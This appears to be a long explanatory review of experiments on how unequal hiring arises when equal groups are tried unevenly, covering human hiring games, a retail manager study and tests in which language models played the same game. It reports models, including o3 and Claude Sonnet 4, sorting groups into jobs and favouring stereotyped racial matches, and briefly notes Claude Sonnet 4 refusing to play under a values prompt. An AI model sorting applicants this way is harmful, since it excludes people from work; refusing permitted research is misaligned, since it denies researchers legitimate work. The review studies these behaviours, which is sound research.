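In the first altered version, participants read that the mayor would give a bonus for variety. The first hire from a group for a given type of job earned one extra point, as much as a successful hire. The second earned an extra half point, and the third an extra third of a point. This bonus shrank faster than in the simulations. In the second version, Bai and colleagues cut everyone's chance of success from 90% to 10% without telling participants. In the third, travel restrictions made two randomly chosen groups unavailable in 90% of rounds.

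The table gives the changes from the normal game. Higher entropy means more even hiring, and smaller distance means people saw the groups as more alike.

| Version | Entropy of hires | Entropy of imagined later hires | Distance on warmth and competence | Distance on status and cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game (actual values) | 2.13 | 2.17 | 1.89 | 2.62 |
| Exploration bonus | +0.40 | +0.37 | −0.34 (18%) | −0.77 (30%) |
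| Success rate of 10% | +0.41 | +0.36 | −0.63 (33%) | −1.07 (41%) |
| Groups unavailable at random | +0.33 | +0.18 | −0.33 (17%) | −0.62 (23%) |

All three changes moved choices and beliefs in the predicted direction. Compared with the mayor's random hires in the earlier experiment, they removed about two-thirds to four-fifths of the unevenness in hiring, but they had less effect on beliefs. Bai and colleagues were testing three interventions at once, so they set a stricter significance threshold of p = 0.0167. The effects of the bonus and of unavailability on perceived warmth and competence met this threshold in the simple comparison (p = 0.009 and 0.011) but narrowly missed it after adjustment for age, gender, race, education and politics (p = 0.017 and 0.021). The effect of the lower success rate was well within the threshold with and without the adjustment.

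Some of the effect on hiring was built into the design. The bonus let people earn as much from variety as from a good hire, so they had a reason to vary their hires whatever they believed about the groups. The travel restrictions often made it impossible to hire from a favorite group. In the imagined hires, which show how much of the change lasted, nearly all of the bonus's effect remained, but the effect of the travel restrictions fell by almost half. Some people who had been forced to try other groups apparently went back to their favorites when they could.

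The lower success rate had the largest effect on beliefs, but some of the 33% reduction could have occurred without people learning that the groups were equal. When nine out of ten hires fail, people may rate every group poorly, and ratings near the bottom of a five-point scale can't differ much. An experiment with success rates between 10% and 90% would help separate these explanations, and it could also show whether bias grows steadily with success or jumps at some threshold.

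### What the experiments leave open

Bai and colleagues conclude that the cost of exploring drives the bias. Their results show that the bias depends on the task conditions and moves in the direction they predicted. But a simpler habit would produce some of the same results. People who just stay with a group after a success and switch after a failure would stay in nine rounds out of ten when the success rate is 90%, and switch in nine out of ten when it is 10%. At the 10% rate they would seem to be exploring, even though they were not estimating anything or weighing any costs.

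The 2025 paper does not claim to describe how people think ("not intending it as a model about explicit cognitive mechanism") and judges its model by whether the qualitative predictions hold. It also reports large individual differences, with some participants choosing much like the simulated agents and others not. The model can therefore be right about averages but give little help in predicting how biased a given person will become. The model is also hard to refute with numbers, because its exact figures are not expected to match.

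The participants were online workers, most of them American, and the stakes were very low. In the main hiring game, participants could earn at most 40 cents from good hires, on top of $3 for taking part. Real managers may explore less because they lose more from a bad hire, or explore more because they expect to be hiring for years. Every game lasted 40 rounds, so the experiments do not test whether people's choices even out in a longer task. They also do not show how long the beliefs last.

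The same research team found the basic effect repeatedly. The normal game in their third study, run on a different recruitment platform, produced nearly the same entropy as the main experiment (2.13 compared with 2.17). There seem to be no replications of these group experiments by independent teams. The nearest independent work, on planted preferences between two options, has mixed results. Harris and colleagues found that such preferences last where rewards are frequent, and PsyPost reports follow-up experiments in which people who had come to prefer the worse of two options took a very long time to learn that the other was better. But Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues found no lasting preference in their two-bag experiment when people could gain but not lose, as in Toma City.

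### Managers and real groups

Meleady and Forder (2019), in *When contact goes wrong*, found that people in Britain who had negative contact with European immigrants were more prejudiced against them and more inclined to avoid them. Outside the laboratory, people already have opinions about the groups they meet, so in a survey like this, prejudice could be a cause of the bad contact as well as a result of it.

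The retail study by Benson and Lepage gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because it follows the same managers over time. Its main analysis covers 7,615 new managers and the 138,323 Black and white workers they hired. A hire counted as a bad experience if the worker quit or lost the job within three months. After a bad first experience with Black hires, managers hired about 14% fewer Black workers over their next three rounds of hiring and about 5% fewer over the three after that. A good first experience had no lasting effect, and neither did a bad first experience with white hires.

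This asymmetry fits the hot-stove effect better than the lucky early hire story, and it also fits Lepage's economic model, in which bad impressions outlast good ones. The response to bad white hires may be weaker because, as Benson and Lepage suggest, managers start with less information about minority workers, so each experience with them changes managers' views more. Consistent with this, the effect was stronger in areas with fewer Black residents and among less experienced managers.

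Managers also responded to workers they inherited from a predecessor, which fits the finding that people can form a bias from choices they did not make. But managers apparently ignored their colleagues' hires, while the watchers in Toma City learned readily from a stranger's results. This may be because the watchers saw every outcome and had nothing else to attend to, while a manager may know little about how a colleague's hires turned out.

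After managers had a bad experience, the Black workers they later hired were less likely to leave early. Benson and Lepage think these managers had set a higher standard for Black applicants. The model doesn't include this response, because its agent can choose a group but can't look for a stronger applicant within it. A higher standard is unfair to applicants, but it could also help correct a manager's mistake, because the people who meet it will tend to do well.

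The bias did fade. About a third of managers who had a bad first experience hired a Black worker in their next round of hiring, a share some 15 percentage points lower than among other managers. After twelve rounds, or roughly two and a half years, the share who had hired at least one more Black worker was only 5 points lower than among other managers. This is possibly because managers chose from shortlists drawn up by the store's personnel staff, which did not always include someone from the group they preferred. In the exploration account's terms, the shortlists may have worked like a mild version of the travel restrictions.

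It is harder to tell whether these stores were a reward-rich setting, because that depends on what managers counted as a successful hire. About four in five new hires of either race got through their first three months without quitting or losing the job, but only about one in ten stayed in the same position for a year. If success meant avoiding an early exit, it was common, and the account predicts strong bias. If success meant staying a year, it was rare, and the account predicts that managers would have kept looking. The experimenters could define success as a point on the screen, but anyone predicting bias in a real workplace first has to find out what the manager counts as a good result.

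## Do language models sort equal groups into different jobs?

The retail managers had work experience, shortlists of candidates and their own ideas of what made a good hire. A language model in a hiring game has only its weights and the text in its context, so experimenters control nearly everything it can learn about the groups. Wu and colleagues had models play the hiring game that Bai and colleagues had given people. They posted the experiment in November 2025 and presented it as a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Two of the four authors, Bai and Griffiths, had also worked on the human experiments, so the materials match closely, but the two sets of results do not come from independent teams.

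### One round of the game

At the start of each run, the researchers gave the model the same role that people had played, a hiring consultant to the mayor of Toma City who earns a point toward a bonus for each good hire. The same message listed 20 occupations in four rows of five. One row included lawyers and bankers, another doctors and teachers, a third childcare aides and waiters, and the last janitors and cashiers. The rows match the four combinations of status and trust from the human research, although the message does not label them.

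The model then filled the vacancies one at a time. For each, it received a job title and the sentence "A new Tufa, Aima, Reku, and Weki just applied for this position." It had no names, résumés or interviews, so the applicants differed only in their group. The model picked one applicant, who had a 90% chance of success, as in the human game. A line with the group, the job and the points earned was then added to the context.

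The wording may have nudged the models toward sorting. The rows separate the job types in advance, and the instructions include the remark that "jobs may require different kinds of skills", which a model could take as a hint that the groups have different skills. But Wu and colleagues based their wording on the materials for human participants, so it can explain a difference between people and models only if models respond more strongly to such hints.

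In some runs the model had to answer at once (direct prompting), and in others it had to write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). Each combination of model and prompt played 30 runs of 40 rounds, with the jobs in a new order each time, for a total of 1,200 hires.

Wu and colleagues list 16 models, although Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, gives the number as 15 in a report on the conference version. Seven of the 16 count as frontier models in the main comparison with people:

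- Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic)
- Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google)
- GPT-4o and o3 (OpenAI)
- Llama 4 Maverick (Meta)
- Qwen 2.5 72B (Alibaba)
- DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek)

Two of these, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so they needed only one kind of prompt. The other five models each had two kinds, making twelve combinations of model and prompt in the comparison.

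### Measuring the sorting

The main measure, the stratification index (SI), starts from the way one group's hires divide among the four job types. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the group's hires in each type, their entropy is

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄).

Entropy is 2 bits when the hires divide equally among the four types and 0 when they all fall into one. SI is the average shortfall from 2:

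SI = average over runs of [2 − average over groups of H(p)].

Suppose a group gets ten jobs, seven of one type and one of each of the other three types. Its entropy is 1.36 bits, so it contributes 2 − 1.36 = 0.64.

An SI above 0.64 means that the decision-maker never tried at least one group in at least one type of job. Each run has ten jobs of each type. Trying each of the four groups once in each of the four job types takes 16 hires, and the remaining 24 jobs can then go to one favored group per type. If each type has a different favorite, every group ends with a 7, 1, 1, 1 split and SI is 0.64, the highest score possible when every group gets at least one job of every type.

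Random assignment scores 0.25 on average because small samples are uneven by luck, so only the excess over 0.25 reflects the decision-maker's choices. Ten hires can't divide equally among four types, and even the most even split (3, 3, 2, 2) contributes 0.03. A less even split contributes more, such as 0.15 for (4, 3, 2, 1) and 0.31 for (5, 3, 1, 1). If each of a group's ten hires is equally likely to be of any type, the group's entropy averages 1.75 bits, which gives an expected contribution of 0.25.

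SI does not measure how many jobs each group gets. If one group gets all 40 jobs, ten of each type, SI is 0 even though the other three groups get no work. The first group's hires are spread evenly across the job types, so it contributes 0, and the other groups have no hires to measure.

If each of those three groups instead gets a single job, SI depends on how the groups are weighted in the average. A group with one hire has an entropy of 0 and contributes the full 2. SI is about 1.5 if all four groups count equally and about 0.15 if they count in proportion to their hires. Wu and colleagues define SI as an average over groups. They also prove that it equals mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's group reduces uncertainty about their type of job, but in that proof they weight groups by their hires. The two versions agree when groups get equal numbers of jobs and can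 differ widely when one group gets hardly any.

A second measure, between-group divergence (BGD), compares the groups with one another. For two groups whose hires divide as p and q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½[H(p) + H(q)].

The divergence between two groups is 0 if they have the same pattern of jobs and 1 if they have no job type in common. BGD averages this divergence over pairs of groups and then over runs. If two groups both work only as janitors and cashiers, each contributes the maximum to SI, but the divergence between them is 0.

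The third measure, GASI (short for group assignment stochasticity index), applies the same comparison to one group in two different runs:

GASI = average over groups and pairs of runs of JSD(p in one run, p in the other).

Wu and colleagues write both formulas with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but their appendix refers to its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. Their published numbers fit the distance. Random hiring should give a divergence of roughly 0.1 and a distance of roughly 0.3, and they report 0.29 for BGD.

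If every run sorted the groups perfectly, but chance decided each time which group got which job type, a group would get the same type in a quarter of all pairs of runs. The distance would be 0 for those pairs and 1 for the rest, so GASI would be 0.75. If the same groups always got the same jobs, GASI would be 0. But random hiring also produces a GASI a little under 0.3, because two samples of about ten hires rarely match. A low or middling GASI is therefore hard to interpret without the SI.

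### Models sorted more than people did

All twelve combinations of frontier model and prompt scored above the human average. The table gives the main results, with an example of how ten hires could be divided among the four job types to produce a similar score.

| Who did the hiring | SI | 95% confidence interval | Split of ten hires with a similar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 0.22 to 0.29 | 5, 2, 2, 1 |
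| People | 0.84 | 0.79 to 0.89 | 7, 2, 1, 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.72 to 1.05 | 7, 2, 1, 0 |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 | | Between 8, 2, 0, 0 and 9, 1, 0, 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | | Between 8, 2, 0, 0 and 9, 1, 0, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct prompt | 1.79 | 1.70 to 1.87 | Between 9, 1, 0, 0 and 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | | Between 9, 1, 0, 0 and 10, 0, 0, 0 |

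The frontier average is about 65% higher than the human score. Chance alone produces a score of 0.25, and after subtracting that from both, the frontier average is almost twice the human score, at 1.14 compared with 0.59. The exception is Qwen with written reasoning, the lowest-scoring combination. Its interval contains the entire human interval, so it may have sorted no more than people do.

BGD scores follow the same order, with 0.29 for random assignment, 0.56 for people and an average of 0.69 for the frontier models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.71 and o3 scored 0.80. The groups therefore ended up in different jobs from one another, as well as in narrow ranges of jobs. GASI averaged 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people, which suggests much of the pattern changed from run to run.

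These scores also limit how much the models can have explored. There are 16 combinations of group and job type, and at most 12 can go untried, because someone has to fill each type of job. To reach an SI of 1.39, the frontier models must have left at least a third of the combinations untried on average. For o3, the average is at least ten. In a typical run, o3 must have found a group for each type of job almost immediately and hardly ever tried another.

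The human SI of 0.84 suggests that people favored different groups for different jobs, a question that Bai and colleagues' entropy measure left open. A group that dominated every type of job would add little or nothing to the score. The weighting problem leaves some doubt, because groups with very few hires could have raised the score.

### How far to trust the comparison

The human score comes from 200 people, who varied widely. The width of their confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.36, so the average frontier model sorted about as strongly as a person one and a half standard deviations above the human mean. Participant 153, who matched one group to each type of job, would have scored close to the maximum. Some people therefore hired the way o3 did, but o3 did so in run after run.

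The 30 runs of a model also differ from a sample of 30 people because they all use the same weights and vary only in the order of the jobs, the luck of the outcomes and the randomness in how the model produces text. A confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4 shows how precisely the researchers measured that model in this game, but not how much the results would vary with another model or another wording of the instructions.

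The incentives also differed, since participants earned real money while the model's bonus existed only in the text. The model had an exact record of every early success, whereas a person who partly forgets an early round may try another group by accident. The experiment does not separate the effect of a better record from that of a different way of choosing.

The models can also be compared with the simulated agents in the exploration account by converting the SI to the entropy scale that Bai and colleagues used. If hires were spread equally over all 16 combinations of group and job type, their entropy would be 4 bits. Sorting lowers this by the SI, at least when each group is weighted by its number of hires, and any difference in how many jobs the groups get lowers it further. Subtracting the SI from 4 and multiplying by 0.69 therefore gives the highest possible entropy on Bai and colleagues'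 scale. For people, this gives 2.19, close to the 2.17 they measured.

The same conversion gives at most 1.81 for the frontier models. The account's simulated agents, which used Thompson sampling, averaged about 1.95, assuming random hiring comes to about 2.6, as it should over 40 rounds. The frontier models therefore seem to have concentrated their hires more than the simulated agents did, while people concentrated theirs less. The conversion is rough, and weighting the groups differently could close the gap for the average model, though probably not for o3. The bias is in the direction the account predicts, but its size suggests that some models explore less than Thompson sampling would.

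### Refugees, conscripts and a tool for hiring

Wu and colleagues changed the story to see whether the effect depended on Toma City. In one version, the model worked for a Canadian ministry and filled 40 places for refugees in 15 cities, which the instructions divided into northern, western, southern and eastern regions. The refugees were Taz, Udi, Ket or Tofa. These are real peoples from Siberia and the Caucasus, but the largest has fewer than 8,000 members, so the researchers expected models to have few associations with them. In another, the model was a conscription officer who assigned members of four clans, again the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, to numbered camps in four branches of the military.

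Neither version had points or a bonus. The only feedback after each decision was whether the person had adapted to the new city or camp. The five frontier models without built-in reasoning completed both versions, with direct prompts and with written reasoning. Their SI averaged 1.13 for the refugees and 1.26 for the conscripts.

Both averages are well above chance, so the models did not need a promise of points, or jobs that differ in status and trust, to sort the groups. Nothing about "Camp 417" suggests what kind of person would do well there, and the camps in a branch have little in common except the branch name. The models still carried their choices from one camp to others in the same branch. In the simulations by Bai and colleagues, the agent generalizes through a job's status and trust scores, but a shared label seems to be enough for a language model.

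These versions keep most of the game's structure, though. The model still chooses among four groups to fill places in four categories, and it gets clear, immediate feedback. The instructions to the conscription officer invite sorting more openly than those in the hiring game, because they ask the model to determine which conscripts best suit each branch when it knows only their clans. People did not play either version, so there is no human average to compare these scores with.

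Wu and colleagues also tested a version of the game that was a little closer to how language model agents work. It used ReAct, a common agent framework in which a model alternates between writing down its reasoning and using a software tool. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool that assigned a member of a chosen group to the current vacancy and reported success or failure. GPT-4o's SI was 1.11 and Gemini's was 1.42.

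Both models still sorted the groups into different jobs when run as agents. But the agents tested were very simple, with a single tool and no way to look up anything about the applicants. A recruiter's agent might read résumés, search for missing details or ask for an interview, each of which would give it information about an applicant besides their group.

### When GPT-4o seemed to hire evenly

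One other experiment appears at first to contradict these results. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025), ten GPT-4o agents acted as hiring managers and chose among ten equally productive groups for 200 rounds. When each manager learned only from its own hires, every group received between 5% and 15% of the jobs. When the managers could see one another's choices and outcomes, about 80% of the jobs went to a single group.

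Individual managers in the first condition may have had favorites even though the groups' shares were fairly even. The shares combine the hires of ten managers, so they could look balanced if each manager favored a different group. The reported entropies support this possibility. Gao and Bai found that connecting the managers lowered the entropy of their combined hires by 1.713, or 58.4%, which implies that it was about 2.9 bits for the isolated managers. Ten groups with equal shares would give 3.3 bits, and any market in which every share lies between 5% and 15% would give at least 3.1. Individual markets must therefore have been less even than the published range suggests.

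If every manager had hired from one randomly chosen group throughout, the combined entropy would have averaged about 2.55 bits. The isolated managers' combined entropy falls between that value and the value for perfectly even hiring. They evidently explored somewhat, but the combined figures do not show how much each manager explored.

Gao and Bai's game also differs from the one in Toma City in ways that could encourage exploration. Their software turned the raw results into a summary of what the manager should believe about each group, because they did not expect GPT-4o to do the statistics well, while the managers in Toma City had to draw their own conclusions from a transcript. Gao and Bai's game also had no job types, so an SI would be meaningless for it, because a manager could favor a group but could not sort groups into different kinds of work.

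The results for connected managers do agree with Wu and colleagues on one point. Gao and Bai ran the same game with 2,000 people and with simulated agents that used Thompson sampling. GPT-4o produced more unequal hiring than either group, and its results varied less from one market to the next. The models played for 200 rounds and the people for only 50, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

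### Which models the evidence covers

Wu and colleagues tested only models released by mid-2025. The oldest, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, were already out of date by then, and the newest include Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. There seem to be no published results from the hiring game for models released in 2026, and no replication by a team without Bai or Griffiths.

The exact scores are a poor guide to what a current model would do, because developers have since changed how they train models to reason and to work as agents, and either change could make a model explore more or less. The sorting may persist, though, because within each model family that Wu and colleagues tested, the newer and larger models sorted the groups more.

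## Does the bias in models rise and fall as the account predicts?

Many tendencies besides reward-seeking could make a model sort groups into different jobs, so high stratification scores alone only weakly support the exploration account. The account also predicts when those scores should rise and fall, which is easier to prove wrong. Wu and colleagues tested part of this prediction by changing the hiring game, mostly with the five frontier models that lack built-in reasoning.

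At its most basic, the account predicts that models choosing for themselves will hire less evenly than random assignment would, and that their assessments will show larger differences between the groups than those of a model given only a record of random hires. The models did hire much less evenly, but there seem to be no published results for the second comparison.

### When most hires fail

Wu and colleagues cut every applicant's chance of success from 90% to 10% without changing the instructions. The exploration account predicts that repeated failures should make a decision-maker keep switching between groups. If an agent uses Thompson sampling and keeps a separate record for each type of job, its hires should be about as even as random ones, or more even, with a stratification index (SI) of roughly 0.25 or lower.

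People came close to this. The entropy that Bai and colleagues measured at the 10% rate converts to a human SI of at most 0.34.

Sorting fell among the models too, but much less consistently. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Only two of the ten combinations of model and prompt scored below the random baseline: GPT-4o with direct answers and Claude Sonnet 4 with written reasoning. Wu and colleagues conclude that success rates are not the only cause of the sorting.

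A score just above the baseline, such as Llama's 0.31, is compatible with the account, but Llama's 1.23 is hard to reconcile with it. To score that high, Llama must have left several of the 16 combinations of group and job type untried in a typical run, even though nine in ten of its hires failed. An agent seeking reward would do this only if it expected the untried groups to be even worse.

Models also tended to stick with one option in a simpler game. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets 100 times. In one version, each planet yielded gold 25% of the time. At the least random settings, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs, and they switched after only 3% to 9% of their failures. In earlier research, people had divided their choices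 almost equally on average. The models had to answer with a single letter, so these results are most comparable to the direct answers in the hiring game.

The account can explain this persistence if the models expected little reward from untried planets. A greedy agent that expects zero reward from an untried planet will never leave one that has given a reward even once, because that planet's average stays above zero. But nobody measured what the models expected, so this explanation comes only after the fact.

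Wu and colleagues came close to measuring expectations in another version of the hiring game. They asked GPT-4o what percentage of the population could succeed in each job, then used its answers as the true success rates for every group. The answers ranged from 6% to 87%, lowest for jobs like doctor and highest for jobs like janitor. GPT-4o's SI was 0.82 with direct answers and 0.60 with written reasoning. Both scores were lower than when every hire had a 90% chance of success, but well above its score at 10%, where its hiring was nearly random.

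This ordering is the best evidence for the success-rate prediction in models, because it comes from one model in three settings. However, when jobs have different success rates, the model can also misjudge a group in a new way. A group that has succeeded as janitors and failed as doctors may look suited to janitors' work, even though the doctors' jobs were harder for everyone.

The same runs could also show whether expectations matter, but not from the published scores, which combine all the jobs. If the success rate itself determines how strongly a model sorts, GPT-4o should have had clear favorites for janitors' jobs and weak ones for doctors' jobs. If success matters only relative to the model's expectations, its favorites should have been about equally strong in both, because the researchers had matched the rates to those expectations.

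The results therefore partly fit the success-rate prediction. Failure usually made the models' hiring more even, but how much depended on the model and on whether it reasoned in writing. The researchers left out o3 and DeepSeek-R1 because of the cost, so we don't know whether o3, which sorted most strongly in the original game, would respond to failure.

### Paying for variety

The exploration bonus had a much larger effect. The instructions said that the mayor would pay extra for variety, and that the bonus would shrink each time the model hired from a group it had already hired from for that job. As in the human game, the bonus for each hire was

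1/(1 + number of earlier hires from that group for that type of job).

Suppose ten jobs of one type become available. If the model divides them 3, 3, 2, 2 among the four groups, the bonuses are

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + 2 × (1 + 1/2) = 6.67 points.

If one group gets all ten jobs of a type, the bonuses add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93 points. Over 40 jobs, ten of each type, spreading the hires across groups earns about 15 more points than giving each type of job to a single group. That is large compared with the roughly 36 points that good hires bring in.

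Almost every combination of model and prompt then scored below both the random baseline and people who played for the same bonus. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception and kept sorting the groups. The result fits the account's prediction, but it is weak evidence that the models had avoided exploring because of what they might lose by it. The bonus was large enough to change the best choice even for a decision-maker who firmly held a false belief.

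After ten successes with one group in one type of job, an agent expects to lose 0.42 points by switching to an untried group. But the untried group brings a bonus of 1 point, while the first group's bonus has fallen to 1/11, or 0.09. Switching gains 0.91 points in bonus and 0.49 points overall, so the agent should spread its hires even if it places no value on learning about the groups.

Scores below the random baseline also suggest that the models were following the goal of variety. Random hiring scores 0.25, while a 3, 3, 2, 2 split scores 0.03. Deliberately rotating the groups would produce such balanced hiring, while merely becoming more willing to try other groups usually would not. The models could rotate the groups without calculating the bonus, as the instructions described how it would shrink but gave neither the formula nor its size.

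A test with a smaller bonus could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the bonus were one-fifth as large and the model were told so. After one success, a greedy agent would stay with the same group, because switching to an untried one would lose it an expected 0.17 points on the next hire and gain it only 0.1 in bonus. A model that still spread its hires would be treating the mention of variety as an instruction.

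Researchers could also withdraw the bonus partway through and see what the model does next. In people, nearly all of the bonus's effect persisted when they later imagined new hires, but there seem to be no comparable results for models.

### Asking for fairness

Wu and colleagues also tried three prompts that mentioned values without offering a reward. One added "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the instructions. Another told the model it was an assistant that valued equality and fairness, among other things. The third described Toma City as having "a shared norm of valuing diversity." These prompts sometimes reduced sorting, but far less than the bonus did. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when given the prompt about its own values.

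The researchers conclude that models respond better to values when acting on them has a concrete, measurable reward. But their comparison doesn't isolate the reward, because the bonus prompt was also much more specific: it specified what to vary and that repeated hires would count for less. "Fair" could mean giving every group an equal share of each type of job, or it could mean judging applicants by the past performance of similar applicants, which would preserve the sorting. Testing an instruction to hire equally from every group for each type of job, with no bonus, would show whether the models needed a reward or just a clear request.

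The exploration account gives no reason to expect a large effect from these prompts, because they don't change how much an agent expects to lose by trying another group. Their weak effect therefore doesn't count against the account. It is still a practical problem for employers, who may find it easier to add a sentence about fairness than to change an agent's goal.

### The price of the bonus

Rewarding variety doesn't lead to worse hires when the groups are equal, but it can when they differ. Wu and colleagues found that when each group was secretly suited to one type of job, the bonus for variety could lower the share of successful hires.

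The loss depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose a consultant already knows that one group succeeds 90% of the time in a certain type of job and the other three only 10% of the time. Without the bonus, it should give all ten jobs to the best group, for an average of 9 good hires. With the bonus, it earns most by giving seven jobs to the best group and one to each of the others. This earns 12.2 points, compared with 11.9 for hiring only from the best group, but the employer gets an average of 6.6 good hires.

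If the four groups' success rates are instead 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%, the consultant earns most from a 3, 3, 2, 2 split. The employer then gets 8.35 good hires out of ten instead of 9. This loss may be acceptable for the sake of giving every group a chance, but an employer can't predict its size without knowing how much the groups differ. If it knew they were equal, it could tell the model to rotate the groups and would not need a bonus.

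### Unavailable groups and existing stereotypes

Making groups unavailable at random would test the account better than the bonus does, because it forces a decision-maker to collect new evidence without rewarding variety. No one seems to have reported results from this test in models, though it would need only a small change to the game.

Wu and colleagues tested what happens when a model may already associate groups with particular jobs. They replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and chose jobs that match American stereotypes about each group. For example, the jobs associated with Asian applicants included software engineer and data scientist. They ran this version on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

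| Model and prompt | SI | GASI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 1.52 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, written reasoning | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, written reasoning | 1.29 | 0.30 |

GASI averaged 0.52 for the frontier models when the groups were invented, so the lower values here mean that the same groups tended to get the same jobs each time. This fits the prediction that an initial preference determines which group becomes the favorite.

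The account also predicts that an initial preference will make a decision-maker settle faster, and that the preference will last where success is common but fade where it is rare. The published scores don't show how quickly the models settled, and the researchers did not run this version with a low success rate. Such a run would show whether a model learns from its task history or keeps its stereotypes despite repeated failures.

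### Could a good explorer have found the best group?

Under the exploration account, reward-seekers can miss small real differences between groups as well as imagine false ones. According to Bai et al. (2022), people learn only enough about each group to find one that rewards them. To test whether models miss real differences, Wu and colleagues gave each group a 90% success rate in one type of job and rates of 85%, 80% and 75% in the other three, with a different best group for each type of job.

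GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash played 30 runs with each kind of prompt. After the last hire, the researchers asked which group was most likely to succeed at a job from each of the four types. They asked each question separately so that one answer could not influence the next. The models named the best group 26.3% of the time, the second-best 29.0%, the third 21.5% and the worst 23.3%, compared with the 25% each that guessing would give.

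The researchers then doubled the game to 80 rounds and told the models so in advance. The models named the best group 26.2% of the time, so the extra rounds made no difference. According to the paper, early results swayed the models so easily that they did not explore enough to benefit from a longer game.

However, even a very good explorer would have struggled to find the best group. There are 16 combinations of group and job type, so 40 hires allow an average of only 2.5 observations of each, and 80 hires allow 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 90% and 85% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about

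(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15)/0.05² ≈ 680

observations of each group in that type of job.

An agent needs less evidence to name the group most likely to be best than to prove that the group is better, so a useful comparison is how often different strategies would name the right group. An even explorer here tries every group equally often in each type of job, then names the one with the most successes, guessing if there is a tie. The greedy agent keeps a separate record for each type of job, starts with an estimate of 50% for every group and names the group with the highest estimate.

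| Strategy | Names the best group after 40 rounds | After 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Greedy choice | Just under 30% | Just under 30% |
| Even exploration | 31% with two observations of each combination, 34% with three | 39% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.3% | 26.2% |

The 40-round result is very weak evidence about how the models explored, because even an agent that explored evenly would still be wrong about two-thirds of the time, only slightly better than a greedy agent. Each of the models' averages comes from 480 answers, so its margin of error is about 4 percentage points if the answers are independent.

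The 80-round result is more informative. Even exploration should have raised the score to 39%, well outside the models' margin of error. Greedy choice would have left it almost unchanged, because a greedy agent makes nearly all its switches early and then keeps hiring from the same group.

This supports the paper's explanation, but the models might instead have hired from enough groups and then failed to use the record properly when they answered the questions. Researchers could test this by showing a model a record with five hires of each combination and asking the same questions. If it named the best group about 39% of the time, poor exploration would be the more likely explanation for the original result.

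Models can find a better option when the difference is large. In another version of Wang and colleagues' planet game, one planet paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. At the least random settings, the models chose the better planet in 95% to 98% of rounds. Gao and Bai also found that extra information helped GPT-4o when groups' success rates ranged from 10% to 90%. Managers that could see one another's results earned 4.75% more than isolated managers, although software had summarized the evidence for them.

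In the hiring game with small differences, a model also had little to gain from finding the best group. Choosing at random would bring an average of 33 good hires in 40 rounds, while choosing the best group every time would bring 36. A model that stopped exploring early might therefore lose very little. The applicants could lose much more, because the model might largely exclude a group from the jobs that group did best.

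### Do longer tasks make choices more even?

Doubling the number of rounds to 80 also gives limited evidence on the prediction that uneven choices level off without going away, because the researchers measured what the models said about the groups and did not report SI for these runs. The groups also differed from each other, while the prediction concerns equal groups. The models' statements did not improve with more rounds, which fits a greedy agent. This is not strong evidence against Thompson sampling, because an agent using it should improve its beliefs about neglected groups only slowly.

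Simpler games provide more direct evidence that uneven choices last. In the 25% version of the planet game, which had 100 rounds, most runs strongly favored one of two equal options. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) found in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* that Mixtral, an older model, usually settled on one of two buttons after a few rounds, even when both gave the same average reward.

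When one option is better, even a much longer task may not lead a model to choose it. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, over 500 rounds. In 90% of runs at the least random setting, the model never chose the best option in the second half of the task.

The evidence therefore fits the prediction in simple games, but the prediction is still untested in the hiring game. To test it, researchers would need to compare SI in the first and second halves of a long run with equal groups. Both scores would need baselines calculated from the same number of hires, since chance makes small samples look more uneven.

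### Why more random words may not help

Many developers try to make a model's output more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token (a word or part of a word). The model gives every possible next token i a score, zᵢ. At temperature T, the probability of choosing token i is

exp(zᵢ/T)/Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum covers all possible tokens. A higher T makes unlikely tokens more likely.

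Wu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 for direct answers. They left out Claude Sonnet 4, whose maximum temperature is 1.0. The higher temperature did not significantly reduce sorting in Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick. It significantly reduced sorting in Qwen 2.5 72B (p = 0.04), but Qwen's SI was still 0.91, above the human average of 0.84. When the models wrote out their reasoning, their output became gibberish after seven to ten rounds, at 1.5 and even at 1.2.

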